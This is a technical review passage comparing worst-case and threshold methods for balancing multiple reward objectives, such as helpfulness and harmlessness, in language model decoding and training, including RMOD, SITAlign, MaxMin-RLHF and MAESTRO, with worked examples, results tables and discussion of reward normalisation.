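The formula for the loss from wrong weights gives how much a user with known weights v loses when the model uses the worst-case weights w\* instead. If all the expected values are equal at the solution, the robust policy has the same payoff for every user, and the loss is log Z(v) − log Z(w\*). Users who want the objective that is easiest to improve lose the most. For blocks A and B at λ = 1, a user who cares only about objective 1 loses 0.82, a user with equal weights loses 0.17, and a user who cares only about objective 2 loses 0.01.

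Maximin is hardest to defend when the lowest objective can barely improve. Suppose a developer must choose between two policies, X and Y. The last column gives the lowest weighted sum when the weight on helpfulness can range from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average | Floor | Largest regret | Lowest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
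| Y | 4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

Maximin chooses Y, giving up 5 points of helpfulness for 0.2 points of harmlessness. It would do so even if the gain were 0.001. Whether 3.2 for harmlessness is worse than 4 for helpfulness depends on the units of the two reward models. If no policy can raise the lowest objective, steering stops, as in the earlier example with a third objective.

Son and colleagues argue for maximin on the grounds that critical objectives such as safety should never drop below a certain level. That is a good reason to protect safety, but maximin doesn't set a minimum level. It gives priority to the lowest objective even when that objective is already good enough, and it can't raise an objective to an acceptable level if no policy can. Other rules keep some protection against bad weights without such extreme trade-offs.

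### Minimax regret

Regret is the loss that a user with weights w suffers because the model uses policy π instead of the best policy for those weights. Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise over π the maximum over w of J_w(π_w) − J_w(π).

J_w(π_w) is convex in the weights and J_w(π) is linear, so the regret is largest when all the weight is on one objective. This leaves only one case to check per objective. Let b_i be the highest value of J that a policy can reach with all the weight on objective i. Minimising the largest regret is then the same as maximising

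min_i ( V_i(π) − b_i ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This game differs from the one in RMOD only in that it measures each objective against the best value that objective could have reached alone. An algorithm could estimate b_i from the values it already has for the sampled blocks.

Policy X has a regret of 0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, while policy Y has regrets of 5 and 0. Minimax regret chooses X because its largest regret is smaller. If every policy scores the same on an objective, that objective has zero regret and does not affect the choice.

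The drawback is that minimax regret doesn't guarantee a minimum value for each objective. With blocks A and B and no KL penalty, the minimax-regret policy picks A two thirds of the time, because this equalizes the regret for both objectives at 2/3. The expected value is then 1.33 for objective 1 and 0.33 for objective 2, which is below objective 2's value of 0.50 under the reference model. Maximin would give both objectives 0.67.

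Regret also depends on options that nobody chooses. Suppose a developer can choose between policies with expected rewards of (6, 4) and (4, 7). Their largest regrets are 3 and 2, so minimizing the largest regret selects the second policy. If a third policy with rewards of (10, 0) becomes available, the largest regrets become 4, 6 and 7, and the choice switches to the first policy.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) also points out that a small regret over one set of options doesn't show that the weights are nearly right, and that the bound doesn't generally carry over to other options. If the only candidates have rewards of (5, 5) and (5.1, 5), for example, the regret is at most 0.1 whatever the weights are. During generation, each block has new candidates, so an algorithm would have to recalculate the regret for each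 block.

### Limiting the weights to a plausible set

Maximin guards against weights that no user may actually have, such as all the weight on harmlessness and none on helpfulness. A developer can instead restrict the opponent to a set W of plausible weights:

maximise over π the minimum over w in W of J_w(π).

As long as any mixture of two allowed weight settings is also allowed, the worst-case weights still come from minimising log Z(w), now only over W. If the only rule is that every weight must be at least m, the opponent gives m to each of the M objectives and puts the rest on the lowest one. The policy then maximises

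m · Σ_i V_i(π) + (1 − M m) · min_i V_i(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The formula gives ordinary maximin at m = 0 and equal weights at m = 1/M. With a minimum weight of m = 0.3, X scores 4.8 and Y scores 3.4, as the last column of the table shows. Even m = 0.04 makes X the better choice. Any positive minimum also prevents choosing (1, 1) over (1, 2), because improving any objective then raises the score.

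Researchers in preference robust optimisation build such sets from partial information, often a person's choices between pairs of options. For the user in the hunting example who prefers the list with advice, the opponent could choose any helpfulness weight between 0.25 and 0.71. Luo and colleagues use a softer limit in MATO, where a penalty keeps the weights near those the user first stated.

The set of weights matters in practice. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues tested the approach on hospital planning in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (2026). They had language models play patients, doctors and managers, and built sets of weights from the spread of the models' answers. The robust method and the average weights led to different decisions in 10 of 16 comparisons for outpatient appointments and 5 of 6 for emergency departments.

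These figures show how often the decisions changed, not whether they improved. When the models chose between pairs of options, their answers depended largely on which option came first, so sets built from such choices may not contain anyone's real weights. The guarantee covers only users whose weights lie inside the set W, and it applies to the weighted sum of the objectives, with no minimum for each one.

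### Thresholds instead of weights

If safety must stay above a certain level, the most direct approach is to state that level. Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, call this satisficing alignment, after Herbert Simon's theory that people often look for options that are good enough on most criteria instead of the best on all. Their method, SITAlign, takes one main objective and sets a threshold c_i for each of the others:

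maximise V_1(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to V_i(π) ≥ c_i for i = 2, …, M.

The solution has a familiar form. With a multiplier μ_i ≥ 0 for each threshold, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref · exp( (V_1 + μ_2 V_2 + … + μ_M V_M)/β ).

A multiplier is zero if the policy more than meets the corresponding threshold. Dividing the multipliers, including the 1 in front of V_1, by their total turns them into preference weights, and dividing β by the same total keeps the policy unchanged. Setting thresholds is therefore another way to choose weights, but it also changes the strength of the KL penalty.

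Blocks A and B can also illustrate thresholds, with objective 1 as the main objective and β = 1. Without a threshold, the policy picks A 88% of the time, and objective 2 has an expected value of 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5 for objective 2, the policy picks each block half the time. The odds of A against B are exp(2 − μ_2), so equal odds require μ_2 = 2. The expected values of objectives 1 and 2 are then 1.0 and 0.5, compared with 0.67 and 0.67 under maximin. The policy meets the threshold for objective 2 and otherwise favors objective 1. A threshold of 0.1 would have no effect, because objective 2 already exceeds it without a constraint.

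The developer has to know a suitable threshold, and there may be no policy that meets it. In the example, no policy can meet a threshold above 1 for objective 2. Without a KL penalty, maximin finds the highest threshold that all the objectives can meet at once. That threshold is always achievable, but it may be higher than necessary or still too low.

Chehade and colleagues suggest finding thresholds by comparing reward scores with judgements of the responses. They generated responses with Zephyr-7B and scored them with a harmlessness reward model, which gave scores from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses scoring at least −12 to be harmless. Some responses that meet this threshold could still be harmful, and SITAlign applies the threshold only to the expected score. A policy whose responses score −2 and −22 equally often has an expected score of −12, so it meets the threshold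 even though half of its responses score below it.

The method recalculates the multipliers at every token. Exact values would take repeated updates, so Chehade and colleagues use a quadratic approximation that estimates them in one step. As a result, the policy may miss the threshold slightly. Their bound on the error grows with the sizes of the thresholds and the multipliers.

With helpfulness as the main objective, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, was 22.3% higher than MOD's. But MOD did better on harmlessness, so much of the difference may come from how each method balanced the two objectives. Raising the threshold lowered helpfulness, while harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same idea in training, with one main objective and adjustable lower limits on the others.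 Its 1.3-billion-parameter models earned higher rewards than the baseline models.

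## Experiments with worst-case weights in decoding and in training

RMOD works with estimated values and a few candidates, so only experiments can show how much of the theoretical benefit of worst-case weights remains. Other researchers use worst-case weights during training, which adds no computation when the model generates text.

### How Son and colleagues tested RMOD

Son and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma-2-2B as the frozen model in all their experiments. For the two datasets of general prompts, they built the value function from a reward model based on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They replaced its last layer with one that outputs a value for each objective, so it can rate a block on every objective in a single pass. Gemma wrote 4 or 16 responses to each training prompt, depending on the dataset, and they trained the value function on the final rewards of these responses.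 Each pass through the training data took about eight hours on one A100 processor.

| Dataset | Task | Objectives | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH, Anthropic's dialogue data | Answer a user | 2: helpfulness, harmlessness | 1,024 |
| UltraFeedback | Follow varied instructions | 5: safety, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | 1,000 |
| ValuePrism | Comment on a situation in one sentence | Up to 10, such as autonomy, justice and compassion | 1,000 |

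The main comparison is with controlled decoding, which uses the same frozen model, value functions and candidates but keeps the weights fixed. Son and colleagues tested it with equal weights and with all the weight on one objective. They did not test fixed weights in between, so the results can't show whether changing the weights during generation helps.

### Rewards for the lowest objective

The table shows the worst-case rewards on HH, as scored by the reward models, for different numbers of candidates (K) and block lengths (B). Responses had at most 256 tokens, so B = 256 means choosing among complete responses.

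| K | RMOD, B = 16 | Equal weights, B = 16 | RMOD, B = 256 | Equal weights, B = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.27 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

RMOD is ahead in every row, by 0.15 points at K = 16 and B = 16. If the reward model's scores were accurate, a response with a lead of 0.15 would be preferred about 54% of the time, so the improvement is modest. But it takes little extra compute. With blocks of 16 tokens, RMOD with four candidates matches equal weights with eight, and RMOD with eight slightly beats equal weights with sixteen. Doubling the number of candidates roughly doubles the amount of text the frozen model generates, whereas computing the weights raised the time per 100 tokens by only 4.5%, from 3.14 to 3.28 seconds. On 100 UltraFeedback prompts, Son and colleagues found no statistically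 significant difference in speed.

Both methods are still slow compared with ordinary generation, which took 0.32 seconds per 100 tokens. At these speeds, a 256-token answer takes about 8.4 seconds with RMOD and 0.8 seconds without steering.

The gain doesn't come from moving further from the reference model. At K = 16 and B = 16, the upper bound on the KL divergence is 27.7 for RMOD and 28.1 for equal weights. The bound depends only on K and the number of blocks, so RMOD's lower value means its responses were slightly shorter on average.

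On UltraFeedback, safety had the lowest reward. Equal weights raised the rewards for the other four objectives but lowered the reward for safety, while RMOD improved safety with only small losses on the others. In one four-block response, truthfulness received most of the weight in the first two blocks. By then the predicted value for truthfulness had risen while the one for safety had stayed low, so some weight moved to safety in the last two blocks.

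Son and colleagues then removed safety, leaving four objectives that tend to rise and fall together. RMOD got a higher average reward on each of them than equal weights did. They take this as evidence that the method also works when objectives don't compete, but worst-case weights can't explain the improvement. Given the same candidates and exact values, no block can beat the one equal weights would choose on every objective at once. The improvement must come from errors in the value function, chance, or effects on later blocks that the values don't capture.

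The same puzzle appears in a published pair of responses to the question "What do you think is the ugliest part of your body?" Equal weights produced a polite deflection with rewards of 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness. RMOD produced an answer about body image and self-confidence, with rewards of 1.41 and 1.15. RMOD's answer has the higher minimum reward, as intended, but also the higher average (1.28 against 0.77), so equal weights would have selected it if both complete answers had been available.

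### What the GPT-4o ratings can show

Son and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate every HH response for helpfulness and harmlessness, in separate requests. A method wins on a prompt if its response's lower rating is higher than the lower rating of the reference model's response.

| Method | Worst-case win rate | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% | 3.28 |
| Best of 16 responses, helpfulness reward only | 58.5% | 1.0 |
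| Distilled RMOD | 57.9% | 0.32 |
| Controlled decoding, equal weights | 57.6% | 3.14 |
| Best of 16 responses, equal weights | 57.0% | 1.0 |
| GRPO training, equal weights | 54.6% | 0.32 |
| DPO training, equal weights | 52.8% | 0.32 |

With 1,024 prompts, the standard error of a win rate p is √( p(1 − p)/1,024 ), or about 1.5 percentage points for each method in the table. RMOD's lead over equal weights is also 1.5 points, or about 15 prompts. If the two rates were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 2.2 points, so a lead of this size would often arise by chance.

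The win rates are not fully independent, because both methods answered the same prompts and were compared against the same reference responses. This can make the comparison more precise, but only if the methods usually agree on which prompts they win. For a lead of 1.5 points to reach two standard errors, the methods would have to disagree on fewer than 6% of prompts. If the rates were independent, a lead of that size would reach two standard errors only with about 8,600 prompts.

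The ratings show that RMOD improves on the unsteered model, since 59.1% is almost six standard errors above 50%. They also favour RMOD over DPO training by almost three standard errors and, less clearly, over GRPO training by about two. They don't show whether RMOD is better or worse than equal weights or its own distilled version.

The results also do not show a clear difference between RMOD and a much simpler method. Choosing the most helpful of 16 complete responses scored 58.5% in less than a third of the time RMOD took, and choosing the most helpful of only four scored 58.2%. Neither version needs a value function or considers harmlessness. This may be because Gemma already handles most dangerous requests safely, so GPT-4o usually rates its responses lower for helpfulness than for harmlessness. The reward models usually score harmlessness lower. If so, RMOD would often give weight to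 the objective that GPT-4o rated higher.

RMOD's worst-case win rate was up to 20% higher than the baselines' when measured with the reward models' scores, a far larger advantage than in the GPT-4o evaluation. The reward models also supplied the training targets for the value functions, so their scores are not an independent evaluation.

### Block size, λ and the number of objectives

Son and colleagues tried blocks of 16, 64 and 256 tokens on HH, and shorter blocks worked better. On UltraFeedback, blocks of 16 and 32 tokens gave the largest improvements. Blocks of 4 and 8 did worse, probably because they gave the value function too little new text to evaluate. RMOD beat the fixed-weight methods at every block length tested on UltraFeedback except 8 tokens.

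The main HH results use λ = 0.5. As λ rose from 0.1 to 10, the weights concentrated on harmlessness, while low λ gave results similar to equal weights. A developer can therefore use λ in practice to choose between protecting the lowest-scoring objective and raising the average. If this pattern comes from stopping the weight updates early, the number of updates and their step size would also change the balance.

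Son and colleagues used ValuePrism to test RMOD with up to ten objectives. The reward is the estimated probability that a comment supports a given value, such as the right to life. RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than equal weights at every number of values tested, but both methods did worse as the number grew. Some decline is expected, because adding an objective can lower the best achievable worst-case reward but never raise it. When the values were added in reverse order, the worst-case reward with only two values was already lower than in the original order, so a few difficult values account for part of the decline.

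### Distilling RMOD into one model

To avoid the tenfold slowdown, Son and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma for three epochs on RMOD responses to 16,000 HH training prompts. The distilled model writes a single response at normal speed. Its worst-case reward was 1.00, compared with 1.27 for RMOD and 0.78 for a model trained with GRPO on the equally weighted rewards. Its KL divergence from the reference model was 8.5, compared with 336 for the GRPO model.

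Generating the training data takes a lot of processor time. Son and colleagues report about two hours for 1,000 test prompts, so 16,000 prompts would take around 32 hours. A service that answers many more prompts than that would save more time than generating the data took. But changing λ or adding an objective to the distilled model requires new data and training.

The distilled model's win rate of 57.9% is about the same as that of controlled decoding with equal weights, which takes ten times as long to generate text. This shows that distillation preserves much of the benefit of searching among candidates. The result is weak evidence about the effect of worst-case weights, because there is no model distilled from equal-weight decoding for comparison.

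### Maximin training for groups of people

Before RMOD, researchers had applied maximin in training, mostly to protect groups of people rather than qualities of a response. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) observe that a single reward model trained on everyone's choices averages their preferences and so favours the majority. They trained such a model on two groups of simulated annotators with different tastes. When the groups were equally large, it predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

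Their method learns a separate reward model for each group, without being told which annotators belong to which group. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats. In the main experiment, every annotator was in the correct group after four rounds. At each step of training the language model, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model with PPO to raise that group's reward.

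The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, chose the trained versions of Tülu 2 7B over the original. It covers three pairs of groups, and the ratios give the groups' relative sizes in the training data.

| Training method | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward model, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
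| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

With a 10:1 ratio, the smaller group did worse than with the original model in all three pairs. But the MaxMin-RLHF models learned from evenly mixed groups, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row, where the differences are between 1 and 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so each rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The results therefore give much stronger support to the claim that a single reward model can neglect a minority than to the claim that maximin training outperforms a single reward model on balanced data.

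Training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives this way makes training unstable, and it proposes a method for combining models after training that takes less compute.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid reward models by building on DPO. Their method shares its initials with GRPO but is unrelated to it. The prompt states which group the user belongs to, and every group g has a weight α_g. After each training example from that group, the algorithm applies

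α_g ← α_g · exp( η · loss ),

rescales the weights to add up to one, and multiplies the model's update by α_g. A correction for group size keeps small groups from being neglected. This is the multiplicative-weights rule from RMOD with the sign reversed, since a high loss is bad and a high reward is good.

Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, training it to prefer each country's most popular answer to another answer picked at random. Over five runs, a version with a squared loss improved the results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. The weights rose for the two countries whose answers the model had predicted worst before this training.

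But a group's loss can be high even when more training can't lower it. If 60% of a group prefer one answer and 40% the other, the lowest possible average DPO loss is 0.67, compared with 0.20 for a group in which 95% agree. The weights would keep shifting to the divided group after the model had learned all it could about it. Maximin has the same problem with an objective that no policy can improve. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be too conservative and suggest mixing the worst-case loss with the average. They also find no significant advantage when groups are balanced and similarly hard to learn.

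### A maximin baseline for several objectives

Son and colleagues adapted the idea to objectives in a baseline called Maxmin-GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes several responses. The algorithm averages each reward over these responses and trains the model on the reward with the lowest average. If the responses to a prompt average 1.2 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, the algorithm trains the model only on harmlessness for that prompt.

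At each step, the algorithm puts all the weight for a prompt on one objective, whereas the exact worst-case weights are often mixed. Over time, alternating between objectives can still act like mixed weights, as long as each update is small. For example, once training has raised harmlessness above helpfulness, the algorithm switches to helpfulness.

Comparing RMOD with Maxmin-GRPO would be the most direct test of whether to apply worst-case weights in training or in decoding, since both could use the same base model, rewards and prompts. The RMOD paper describes Maxmin-GRPO as a baseline but gives no score for it in the text or tables.

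### Training against an adversary that chooses the preferences

MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses the worst case for a different purpose, to choose the preference weights used in training. Its single model receives the user's weights in the prompt and should respond well to any of them. Earlier methods draw the training weights from a fixed distribution, while MAESTRO lets an adversary shift the distribution towards weights at which the model currently gets low reward.

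In symbols, RMOD looks for

max over π, min over w, of J_w(π),

while MAESTRO looks for

max over θ, min over α, of the average of J_w( π_θ(· | w) ) over weights w drawn from distribution α.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. RMOD chooses its policy without access to the preference weights w, so the policy protects a user whose weights are unknown. In MAESTRO, the user states w and the policy depends on it, so the adversary can only affect how well the model learns to follow stated weights.

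A perfect conditioned model would meet both goals. It would achieve the highest possible J_w for every w. By the minimax theorem, its lowest result over all weights would equal the best worst-case result of a policy that isn't given the weights. Users with other weights would do at least as well. In the example with blocks A and B, a user who cares only about objective 1 would avoid the loss of 0.82 that they incur under the robust policy.

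Lee and colleagues point out that a policy that is optimal at every weight setting is optimal under any sampling distribution, so a perfect model wouldn't need an adversary. The adversary matters because real models have limited capacity and training time. Suppose 10% of the sampled weights are hard for the model to satisfy, and an update raises the reward by 0.5 on the easy 90% while lowering it by 0.5 on the rest. The average rises by 0.4, so ordinary training favours the update even though the worst-served users lose.

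### How MAESTRO updates the adversary

The adversary is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over non-negative numbers that add up to one, with a positive parameter α_i for each objective. With two objectives and parameters of (1, 1), all weight settings are equally likely, so half the draws give the first objective a weight between 0.25 and 0.75. Parameters of (5, 5) favour balanced weights and raise that share to 90%, while parameters of (0.5, 0.5) favour the extremes and lower it to 33%.

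An adversary that always picked the single worst setting would train the model only there, and its choice would jump whenever another setting became the worst. A distribution keeps training spread over a range. Each round of training has three steps:

- Draw weights for eight prompts, generate a response to each, and compute a score R for how well it meets its weights.
- Update the Dirichlet parameters.
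- Draw new weights for 64 prompts and train the model with PPO on the weighted rewards.

The update in the second step is

α_i ← α_i · exp( −η d_i ), with d_i = average of (R − b)(log w_i − m_i),

where b is the average score in the batch and m_i is the expected value of log w_i under the current distribution. If responses with an unusually high weight on objective i score poorly, d_i is negative and α_i rises, so such weights become more common.

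For example, suppose the parameters are (1, 1) and there are only three responses. The response with weights (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.3, and the responses with weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) each score 0.6. At η = 0.1, both parameters rise to about 1.003, which makes balanced weights slightly more likely. The steps are small because eight responses give a very noisy estimate.

To compute the score R, the algorithm finds roughly what share of the other responses in the batch this response beats on each objective, then adds up these shares using the weights. Using shares instead of the rewards themselves prevents an objective with numerically large rewards from controlling the adversary. Lee and colleagues call the resulting rule a heuristic because it doesn't follow the exact gradient of the minimax objective.

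The minimax objective also targets the weights where reward is lowest, even if the model could improve more at other weights. Suppose the best possible weighted reward is 2.0 with all the weight on harmlessness and 1.0 with balanced weights. A model that earns 1.2 and 0.95 respectively falls short by 0.8 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, but the adversary would favour the balanced weights because 0.95 is lower. An adversary based on regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, would favour putting all the weight on harmlessness, but it would need an estimate of the best possible reward at each setting. Scoring responses relative to their batch may reduce this problem but doesn't remove it.

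### MAESTRO's results

Training MAESTRO on Llama-2-7B took 8.95 hours, compared with about 20 for each of two other single-model methods, Rewards-in-Context and Panacea. Rewards-in-Context writes target reward values into the prompt, while Panacea feeds the preference weights into the adapter. The table shows averages over five runs on BeaverTails for harmlessness and helpfulness. The last two columns give the lowest and highest weighted rewards across eleven settings of the preference weights.

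| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward | Worst-served setting | Best-served setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.33 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.19 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.56 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.92 |

MAESTRO has the best front and the highest average. At the worst-served setting, it scores 0.35 points more than Bone Soups, a gap many times the variation between runs. At the best-served setting, three of the other methods score higher. The best-served users are probably those who put all the weight on one objective, because the soup methods have a specialist model for them, or something close to one.

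The pattern was similar for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO had a hypervolume of 8.87, compared with 6.98 for Bone Soups, and a reward of 1.08 at the worst-served setting, compared with 0.67. Bone Soups again had the higher reward at the best-served setting, 2.49 compared with 2.19.

The five-run comparison does not include retraining a separate model for each setting. In plots of the fronts, MAESTRO matched or exceeded that approach with less than a tenth of the training time, so the retrained models were probably some way from optimal.

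None of these measures accounts for KL divergence, so some of the differences could come from how far each model moved from the reference. Lee and colleagues found that a weaker KL penalty improved MAESTRO's fronts. They suggest that the same penalty restrains a shared model more than a specialist, because a model shared between M objectives gives each one only about 1/M of the weight a specialist would.

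### How much the adversary contributes

Lee and colleagues isolated the adversary's effect by replacing it with fixed Dirichlet distributions and changing nothing else. They tested parameters of (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (5, 5) on HH data. For harmlessness and helpfulness, (5, 5) was the best of the three. It covered as wide a range of trade-offs as MAESTRO, which was only modestly better along the Pareto front. For humour and helpfulness, (5, 5) was the worst, and MAESTRO beat all three by a much larger margin.

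The adversary's main benefit is therefore that developers don't have to find a suitable distribution for each set of objectives. For harmlessness and helpfulness, most of MAESTRO's lead over other methods probably comes from training one model directly on many stated weights. A developer could find a good fixed distribution by trial and error, but even three trials at nine hours each would take more time than one run with the adversary and the soup methods.

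Other details mattered less. Scaling each reward by its known range, instead of comparing responses within a batch, gave almost the same fronts. MAESTRO still outperformed Bone Soups at three learning rates. Removing the short description of each objective from the prompt reduced the range of trade-offs, particularly for humour and helpfulness.

The training generalised to a new pair of objectives. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness could follow weights on humour and helpfulness when Lee and colleagues changed only the prompt, and the reverse also worked. The trained model's range of trade-offs was four to five times as wide as before this training. When Lee and colleagues rescored the existing responses with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO kept its lead, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind.

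### When the objectives barely conflict

MAESTRO had no clear advantage in summarising Reddit posts for quality and faithfulness. Its hypervolume was 1.48, compared with 1.47 for Bone Soups, and its average weighted reward was the third highest, behind Panacea and Bone Soups. At the worst-served setting, its reward was −0.28, compared with −0.18 for Bone Soups.

Lee and colleagues link this to how little the objectives conflict. They checked how often two reward models rank a pair of responses the same way, where 50% would mean the rankings are unrelated. On BeaverTails, the harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed on 26% of pairs, so a response that is better on one objective is usually worse on the other. The models for the two summary objectives agreed on 44%. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave almost the same summaries at every weight setting, and even separately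 retrained models differed only slightly. A developer can run this check on the untrained model's responses before using either kind of worst-case method.

Neither paper tests the other's method. Both use the same two GPT-2 reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but RMOD's 1.27 and MAESTRO's 0.76 are not directly comparable. RMOD's figure is the reward for the lowest objective when the user states no weights, while MAESTRO's is the lowest weighted sum over eleven stated weight settings. MAESTRO's experiments also use a different base model, different prompts and shorter responses. MAESTRO has no default for users who state no weights. A developer could put worst-case weights in its prompt for these users, which would combine the two approaches at the speed of a single model, but Lee and colleagues did not try this.

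## How reward scales and scoring errors change the result

Worst-case weights favour the objective with the lowest score, so they make sense only if scores for different objectives are comparable. Separately trained reward models don't ensure this, because only differences in reward affect their training, which leaves each model's zero point arbitrary. The size of one point reflects how consistently annotators chose between responses, not how much the objective matters. Some scorers' ranges also differ widely. The harmlessness scores that Chehade and colleagues used to find thresholds ran from −36 to 0, while the ValuePrism rewards are probabilities between 0 and 1.

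### Fixed weights depend on scale but not on constants

Suppose a developer multiplies each reward r_i by a positive number a_i and adds a constant b_i. The weighted sum becomes

Σ_i w_i ( a_i r_i + b_i ) = Σ_i (w_i a_i) r_i + Σ_i w_i b_i.

The last sum is the same for every response, so it cancels. The factors a_i remain and act as extra weights. In the hunting example, equal weights select the list with advice. If the harmlessness model scored responses from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, equal weights would select the refusal, because helpfulness would have an effective weight of 1/11. With a KL penalty, a larger scale also strengthens the steering, because it multiplies the reward but not the penalty.

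An objective's influence is its weight times the spread of its scores among the candidates. A scorer that gives every candidate between 90 and 91 therefore has little influence, even though its scores are high. Similarly, in MOD, a model that training moved further from the reference model has larger log-ratios and so more influence at the same weight.

### Worst-case weights depend on both

Adding constants b_i to the values changes log Z(w) by λ Σ_i w_i b_i. This amount depends on the weights, so it moves the minimum. The table shows the effect for blocks A and B, whose values are (2, 0) and (0, 1), at λ = 1.

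| Change to objective 1 | Worst-case weights | Probability of A | Expected values on the original scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| Add 3 | 0 / 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 and 0.73 |
| Subtract 1 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.67 | 1.33 and 0.33 |
| Halve | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 and 0.50 |

Adding 3 to objective 1's reward raises its score to at least 3, while objective 2 scores at most 1, so objective 2 gets all the weight. Adding 0.19 would have been enough. Subtracting 1.64 or more would give all the weight to objective 1. Halving the scale makes the two objectives symmetric. The policy then picks each block half the time, as the reference model does, so steering has no effect.

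A developer can make any weights w the worst-case weights by choosing what constant to subtract from each objective. Subtracting each objective's expected value under π_w makes all the expected values zero without changing π_w. Equal expected values are the condition for worst-case weights, so w is now worst-case. Maximin therefore replaces the choice of weights with a choice of zero points, and which objective is "worst" depends partly on normalisation.

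### Ways to make the scores comparable

For UltraFeedback, Son and colleagues normalised each reward by subtracting its mean over the training responses and dividing by its standard deviation. The reference model wrote those responses, so a score of zero is average for that model. If safety has the lowest normalised reward after steering, it has improved least relative to its usual variation, but the responses aren't necessarily unsafe. Son and colleagues describe normalisation only for UltraFeedback, so the worst objective on HH may depend on the zero points that two separate reward models happened to learn.

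*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to compute the rewards' mean and deviation once and keep them fixed. When training combines yes-or-no checks with continuous scores, the rewards with the larger range dominate the sum. Recomputing the statistics during training corrects this, but the statistics shift quickly as the policy changes, which makes training unstable. The language model is frozen during decoding, so fixed statistics stay valid as long as the prompts resemble those used to compute them.

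Another option is to normalise each objective's scores over the current candidates. This removes any constant or scale, but it also removes information. Suppose three versions of a bread recipe score 8, 6 and 4 for helpfulness and 9.00, 9.01 and 9.02 for harmlessness. After normalisation, the harmlessness differences, which may be only noise, exactly offset the helpfulness differences at equal weights. Normalisation also hides cases where every candidate is dangerous, because the average candidate always scores zero. This is a serious problem for maximin, which is meant to respond to low absolute scores.

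Scaling rewards by their attainable range doesn't depend on the current batch, but a developer has to know the range in advance. Lee and colleagues point out that Rewards-in-Context requires this information, while MAESTRO doesn't. A single extreme response can also stretch the range and shrink the scaled differences between the other responses.

According to *MPO*, if one reward is lower than the others for every response, the max-min policy will largely depend on that reward. *MPO* therefore subtracts β log E_ref[ exp(r_i/β) ] from each reward. This term is the highest value of reward minus KL penalty that a policy can reach for objective i alone, so *MPO*'s version of maximin is the same as minimax regret. For A and B, it gives weights of 0.47 and 0.53 and a probability of 0.60 for A. Adding a constant to a reward no longer changes the result, but multiplying the reward by a constant still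 does.

The subtraction has a practical advantage for MOD. The normalised reward equals β log(π_i/π_ref), so a developer can find the worst-case weights from the objective-specific models, without reward models, by minimising

average over prompts x of log Σ_y Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i).

### How Swiss-Knife scores and compares candidates

*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) normalises scores across candidates in a decoding method with fixed weights. At each step, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, generates seven possible continuations. Three adapters for a frozen Qwen2.5-7B, trained with DPO for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, then score them. Each score is the implicit reward divided by the number of tokens. For each objective, the method subtracts the mean of the seven scores, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies by the objective's weight.

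By the invariance theorem, normalisation removes the effect of any positive rescaling or added constant, so each objective's influence is exactly its weight. Without normalisation, each objective's influence is its weight times its standard deviation, as derived above. By the same theorem, normalisation changes which weights select a given candidate, but not which candidates can be selected by some choice of weights.

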